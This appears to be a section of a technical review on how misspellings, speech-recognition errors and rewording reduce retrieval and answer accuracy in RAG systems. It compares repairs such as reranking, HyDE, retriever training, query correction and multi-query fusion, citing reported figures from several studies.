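Agents seem to remove spelling errors when they write queries. Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026), in *A Picture of Agentic Search*, recorded the searches of three small open agents on HotpotQA, MS MARCO and a set of open-ended research questions. An ordinary spellchecker found errors in about 16% of the original questions but only 5% of the agents' queries. The comparison doesn't show whether the agents corrected the misspelled words or left them out.

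Correcting a common word is also easier than correcting an obscure name, which the model has to recognize first. QwQ-32B's 13-point loss shows that misspellings can still sharply lower the performance of a model that searches freely. But QwQ-32B was released in early 2025, and newer agents may do better.

Searching again recovers some missed evidence. *Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering* (2026) reports that on 18 of 120 questions, an agent missed the key document in its first round of searching but found it later. On these questions, it scored better than a system with only one round. In one case, the agent found the right passage after restoring a date it had left out of an earlier query. On another question, further searching led it to plausible but wrong evidence, and the one-round system did much better.

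Repeated searches are less useful when they resemble the first one. In *Beyond Parallel Sampling* (2026), four runs on one question all began with the same overloaded query. All four retrieved the same wrong award number from a different paper, and none recovered before reaching its search limit. Pezzuti and colleagues found that agents often return to queries they have already tried, and one run made 186 searches. In real search logs, *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) found that agents mostly narrow a query or move to a neighbouring topic, and broaden it in fewer than 11% of steps. That habit is poorly suited to misspelled or overly specific queries, which may only need the faulty word removed.

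Searching more often doesn't guarantee that a model will answer reworded questions correctly. When Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini 2WikiMultiHopQA questions that people had reworded, it searched 4.95 times per question, up from 3.77 for the originals, but its accuracy fell from 27.0% to 14.6%.

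## Which repairs restore accuracy, and what does that show about the cause?

A repair can show where a fault lies if it changes only one part of the system. If better passages restore a correct answer while the generator still receives the misspelled question, retrieval was at least part of the problem. A failed repair proves less, because the repair itself may be poor.

| Repair | What the search uses | What the generator reads | Added work per question |
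|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger or retrained retriever | User's wording | User's wording | None |
| Reranking | User's wording | User's wording | A second model scores the retrieved passages |
| HyDE | A model-written passage | User's wording | One model call |
| Multi-query search | Several wordings | User's wording | One model call and extra searches |
| Query correction | Corrected wording | Corrected wording | One model call, sometimes an extra search |

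A repair must also help changed queries more than original ones. If it helps both equally, accuracy rises but the loss stays the same.

### A stronger retriever

When Cao and colleagues replaced Contriever with ModernBERT and kept the same generators, the average loss of accuracy fell by about a fifth, from 24.38% to 19.52%. ModernBERT's average loss of recall was also about a fifth smaller than Contriever's (13.3% against 16.7%). The accuracy and recall averages may not cover exactly the same questions, but one would expect this pattern if missed passages cause much of the loss of accuracy. The test cannot show how much of the remaining four fifths comes from retrieval, because ModernBERT also misses more passages when the wording changes.

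Better retrieval can also raise accuracy while increasing the drop caused by errors in the question. Bao (2026), in *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness*, converted written questions to synthetic speech in four accents and transcribed them with the speech recognizer Whisper. The simplest system ran one dense search, and the most complex linked documents through shared names and searched up to three times. With the Nigerian-accented voice, which produced the most transcription errors, F1 on HotpotQA fell by 0.104 for the simplest system (from 0.617 to 0.513) and by 0.142 for the most complex (from 0.730 to 0.588).

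Much of the difference arises because the complex system started with more correct answers. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the two systems lost almost the same share of their original scores (30% and 29%). In 87–96% of the cases where an answer went wrong on that set, the transcript contained a garbled name.

### Reranking the list

A retriever compares vectors that it computed separately for the query and the passage. The reranker in Cao and colleagues' test, a cross-encoder, reads the two texts together and scores the pair, so it can compare "Claiborme" in the query directly with "Claiborne" in the passage. Scoring millions of pairs this way would be too slow, so the reranker reorders only the passages the retriever returned. The generator then gets the new top five.

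On PopQA with ModernBERT, reranking raised recall@5 by an average of 16.56% on changed queries and 7.40% on the originals. The average recall lost when queries were changed fell from 12.3 points to 8.3, so about a third of the loss came from passages that the retriever had found but ranked too low.

Answers improved by only 8.50% on changed queries and 1.83% on the originals. For Qwen 2.5 7B, raising recall on changed queries by about 9 points raised answer match by less than 4 points. The model could presumably answer some of these questions without the recovered passage, and it fails to use some passages it receives. Reranking can also move more distracting passages to the top.

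On MS MARCO, reranking made the system more sensitive to wording. With reranking, ModernBERT's loss of recall on hard-to-read queries rose from 5.8 points to 11.5, and the loss grew for every other type of change except typos. The reranker also takes the changed query as input, so the changes can hurt its performance too. It was trained on MS MARCO questions, which may be why it helped the original wording much more than the changed versions.

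### Searching with a hypothetical answer

In HyDE (Hypothetical Document Embeddings), a language model writes a passage that might answer the question. The encoder turns this passage into a vector, and the retriever looks for real passages with similar vectors. False statements in the invented passage are acceptable because the system uses it only for the search. If a user types "Claiborme", the model may write about Stephen King's novel *Dolores Claiborne*, so the search includes the correct spelling and the answer.

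Across PopQA and MS MARCO, HyDE raised ModernBERT's recall@5 by an average of 2.61% on misspelled, informal, polite and hard-to-read queries. It lowered recall by 11% on round-trip translations and by 5.43% on original queries. HyDE helped the older Contriever much more with typos. On PopQA, typos lowered Contriever's recall by 16.5 points without HyDE and by 4.7 points with it.

The next table shows the relative drop in answer match on PopQA for Qwen 2.5 7B with ModernBERT.

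| Change | No repair | Reranking | HyDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low readability | 19.5% | 13.5% | 14.9% |
| Typos | 22.7% | 15.2% | 10.0% |
| Round-trip translation | 34.1% | 32.2% | 38.6% |
| Informal tone | 13.0% | 4.3% | 7.1% |
| Politeness | 10.8% | 5.7% | 4.5% |

On PopQA, reranking removes two thirds of the loss from informal wording, and HyDE more than halves the loss from typos. Cao and colleagues' conclusion that systems with HyDE or reranking remain similarly vulnerable to changes of wording therefore seems too pessimistic for this dataset.

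The typo result is also some of the best evidence that retrieval errors cause the loss in accuracy. HyDE raised answer match on misspelled questions by about 5.4 points, nearly half of the 11.2 points lost to typos, even though the generator still received the misspelled question. It did not help with the original questions, so a general improvement in retrieval can't explain the gain. Retrieval errors may account for more than half of the loss, because HyDE does not recover every missed passage.

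Neither repair helps much with round-trip translation. If the translation changes "Michael Jack" to "Michael Jacques", HyDE may generate a passage about Jacques and move the search even further from the right page.

### Training the retriever on misspelled questions

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *QE-RAG*, tried to make the retriever itself less fragile. They trained BGE on HotpotQA questions, 20% of which they had misspelled. The training moves a misspelled question's vector towards the passage that answers the correctly spelled version. For a misspelled question q′, its right passage d⁺ and a set of wrong passages dⱼ⁻, the loss is:

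L = −log [ exp(sim(q′, d⁺) / τ) / (exp(sim(q′, d⁺) / τ) + Σⱼ exp(sim(q′, dⱼ⁻) / τ)) ]

Here sim is cosine similarity, and the temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. The loss is small when the misspelled question is much closer to the right passage than to the wrong ones.

For example, suppose τ is 0.1 and there is one wrong passage. If the similarities are 0.7 for the right passage and 0.6 for the wrong one, the fraction is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If training changes the similarities to 0.8 and 0.5, the fraction rises to 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05.

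The wrong passages were a random one from the collection and others from the same training batch. These may be too easy to tell from the right one, since a misspelled query often retrieves passages that closely resemble it.

### Correcting the question with retrieved passages

The same team also built a system that corrects misspelled questions. It first searches with the misspelled question, using the trained retriever. A language model then corrects the question, using the retrieved passages as context. The system searches again with the corrected question and gives the generator that question and the new passages.

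The first search helps because a retrieved passage may contain the correct spelling of a name that the model does not know. However, a model that sees relevant passages may answer the question instead of correcting it. To prevent this, the team fine-tuned the model to write the correct question, using 1,000 HotpotQA examples.

The test used 1,000 questions from each of six sets, with three passages per question. The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over the sets and two generators, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. The standard system's retriever was also trained on HotpotQA, but only on correctly spelled questions.

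| System | No misspelled questions | 20% misspelled | 40% misspelled | Loss from 0% to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 41.84 | 38.04 | 34.39 | 7.45 |
| Trained retriever | 42.33 | 39.09 | 35.08 | 7.25 |
| Trained retriever and correction | 42.33 | 40.16 | 37.52 | 4.81 |

These averages understate the loss on misspelled questions, because most of the questions were spelled correctly. An average loss of 7.45 points when 40% of the questions are misspelled means a loss of about 18.6 points on the misspelled ones. Correction reduces that to about 12 points.

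Training the retriever removed only 3% of the loss at the 40% level, while adding correction brought the reduction to 35%. Zhang, Sun and colleagues measured only answers, so the results don't show whether the trained retriever found more of the right passages. The small gain from training therefore doesn't rule out the retriever as the main problem.

The average also depends heavily on one odd result. On 2WikiMultiHopQA with 40% of questions misspelled, Qwen2 scored 25.19 with the trained retriever and 30.26 with the standard one, while Llama 3 did slightly better with the trained retriever on the same questions. Without Qwen2's result on that set, training removes about 11% of the loss from misspellings instead of 3%. With 20% of questions misspelled and all results included, it removes 15%. Training the retriever probably helps a little, but most of the loss remains.

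Correction repairs the question for both the retriever and the generator, so its larger gain does not show that the generator was at fault. The extra 2.44 points at the 40% level could come from better passages, a clearer question in the prompt, or both. In the team's swap test, repairing either the passages or the question in the prompt improved the answers. The team could have isolated the effect of retrieval by using the corrected question only for retrieval and leaving the misspelled one in the prompt.

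A perfect correction would restore the original question and remove the whole loss, so the remaining 4.81 points reflect errors that the model missed or corrected wrongly and are not evidence of a third cause.

### When a correction does harm

Simply asking a language model to correct the question worked badly in the same study. When none of the questions contained errors, it lowered F1 from 41.84 to 27.93. Models tend to overcorrect, replacing unusual but correct wording with something more common. Because the drop is so large, the models probably also often wrote something other than a corrected question.

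With 20% of the questions misspelled, that system scored 26.89. It lost only about one point to the misspellings but scored 11 points lower than the system with no correction. A repaired system can therefore lose little accuracy to misspellings and still be less accurate than the unrepaired one.

Kotte (2026), in *Not All Queries Need Rewriting*, tested the effect of rewriting on unperturbed queries. An 8-billion-parameter model, Ministral, rewrote each query to make it clearer and add relevant context. This lowered nDCG@10 by 9.0% on the financial questions in FiQA, raised it by 5.1% on a set of questions about COVID-19, and made no significant difference on a set of scientific claims. The COVID-19 result is less certain because that set has only 50 queries.

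The effect of a rewrite depended on whether the new words matched the collection better than the old ones. One FiQA user asked how to "transfer" stock into a retirement account. The rewrite changed this to "rollover", but the relevant document used only "transfer", and the score fell from 1 to 0. In the COVID-19 set, changing "2019-nCOV" to "COVID-19" raised a score from 0.32 to 0.87, because most of the documents used the newer name.

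A more cautious prompt produced fewer harmful rewrites. On FiQA, 35.3% of rewrites made retrieval worse with the standard prompt, 23.6% with a prompt that told the model to preserve technical terms, and 42.4% with one that encouraged free expansion. Kotte's classifier did only slightly better than chance at predicting which rewrites would do harm, even though one of its inputs used the known relevant documents, which a real system would not have.

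Whether a repair is worthwhile therefore depends on how many queries need it. Suppose a share p of queries contain errors, the repair gains g points on those, and it costs h points on the rest. It raises average performance only if:

p × g > (1 − p) × h, or p > h / (g + h)

On PopQA, HyDE raised ModernBERT's recall by 5.2 points on misspelled questions and lowered it by 3.5 points on the originals, so it improves overall recall only if more than about 40% of the questions are misspelled. Qwen 2.5 7B's answers improved by 5.4 points on misspelled questions and worsened by about 1 point on the originals, so the threshold for answers is only about 15%. With Contriever, HyDE improved recall on both the misspelled and the original PopQA questions, so there is no such trade-off.

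Deployed systems tend to use conservative repairs. *chATLAS* (2026) describes an assistant for the ATLAS experiment at CERN that uses a small model, GPT-5 nano, to correct spelling and replace references such as "it" before the search. Its developers found that HyDE improved recall but often added invented context, so they left it out. They also rejected repeated checking and regeneration because they would add delay and complexity.

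*GUIDE* (2026) corrects Chinese search queries by replacing characters only with ones that sound or look similar. According to the paper, false corrections often do more harm than missed typos when a service recommends queries to users. RAG systems need the same caution with rare names, because an unfamiliar name can look like a misspelling of a famous one.

### Does rewriting remove the retriever's biases?

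Correcting the query also cannot change how the retriever represents its documents. In *Masking or Mitigating?* (Findings of ACL, 2026), Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether rewriting the query reduces four biases of dense retrievers: preferences for short documents, for the query's exact words, for answers near the beginning of a document, and for repeated names.

The team used pairs of documents that both contain the answer but differ in one of these features. For each pair, they subtracted the retriever's score for the ordinary document from its score for the favoured one. They then calculated a t-statistic over 200 pairs for each bias:

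t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √200)

Rewriting the queries with a language model reduced the average size of t across six retrievers and four biases from 8.72 to 4.02, which the paper reports as a 54% reduction in bias. HyDE reduced bias by 20%.

But t can fall without any change in the retriever's average preference. If the average difference is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.10, t is about 7.1. If rewriting doubles the standard deviation, t halves, even though the average difference is still 0.05. Goyal and colleagues think this explains part of the result. After rewriting, the retrievers' scores depended more strongly on the position of the answer and on repeated words.

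Rewriting also failed when several biases were combined. In 250 harder pairs, the wrong document had all four features that retrievers favor but no answer, while the right document had the answer in the middle of unrelated text. The table shows how often three of the retrievers scored the right document higher.

| Query | RetroMAE | Contriever | CoCoDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
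| Rewritten | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| HyDE | 2.8% | 4.0% | 20.0% |

CoCoDR achieved the best result, 26%, when combined with a version of HyDE whose model was first trained on each pair's source document. A real system could not do this for each question, because it would have to identify the right document before retrieving it.

The study suggests that some retrieval errors would remain even if every user wrote a perfect query. It does not measure how much accuracy query rewriting restores, because it did not use misspelled queries or generate answers.

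### Several searches at once

Multi-query search runs the original question alongside one or more rewrites, in the hope that at least one finds the right passage. A common way to merge the results is reciprocal rank fusion, which *Engineering the RAG Stack* (2026) gives as:

score of a passage = Σ 1 / (60 + its rank in each list)

This rewards passages that appear in several lists, which can hurt accuracy when only one of the queries is good. Suppose a corrected query ranks the right passage first, but the misspelled query misses it. The right passage then scores 1/61, or 0.016. A wrong passage that ranks tenth in both lists scores 2/70, or 0.029, and ranks above it.

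Medrano, Verma and Chhabra (2026), in *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion*, tested RAG Fusion on 115 synthetic support questions at Dell. Adding one rewritten version of each question lowered the share of questions with a relevant article in the top ten results from 51% to 48%, or to 44% when the prompt asked for more varied wording. The share with a relevant article in the top three rose by up to 4.3 percentage points, but the team could not rule out chance. Retrieval also took about a fifth longer.

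When a reranker scored the merged list against the rewrite instead of the user's question, the share of questions with a relevant article in first place fell from 30% to as low as 8%. *When More Reformulations Hurt* (2026) recommends always reranking against the original query, which keeps rewrites from shifting the results away from what the user asked. If the question is misspelled, however, the reranker then scores articles against the misspelled text, even if the rewrite corrected it.

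The Dell questions contained no deliberate errors, but Bao tried a similar method on questions that speech recognition had garbled. The system produced up to five transcripts of each recording, searched with each one, and gave the generator all the results. In a separate test, it replaced each name in the transcript with the most similar-sounding name in the collection. Each method recovered less than half of the lost F1. Several transcripts help little if they all get the name wrong, and the most similar-sounding name may belong to someone else.

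Hybrid retrieval combines word matching, such as BM25, with the vector similarity used in dense retrieval. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) explains that BM25 is often safer than dense retrieval for rare words such as names and product codes. Hybrid retrieval should therefore help when a user rephrases a question but spells the name correctly. However, it does not always help, even on clean queries. *Qwen Goes Brrr* (2026) found no gain over dense retrieval on Ukrainian questions that relied heavily on synonyms, and *SPARC-RAG* (2026) found only small and inconsistent differences across five question sets.

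Hybrid retrieval helps less when the name itself is misspelled. Ranjbar and Baghbani's film search already used hybrid retrieval but still missed many records when the titles contained errors.
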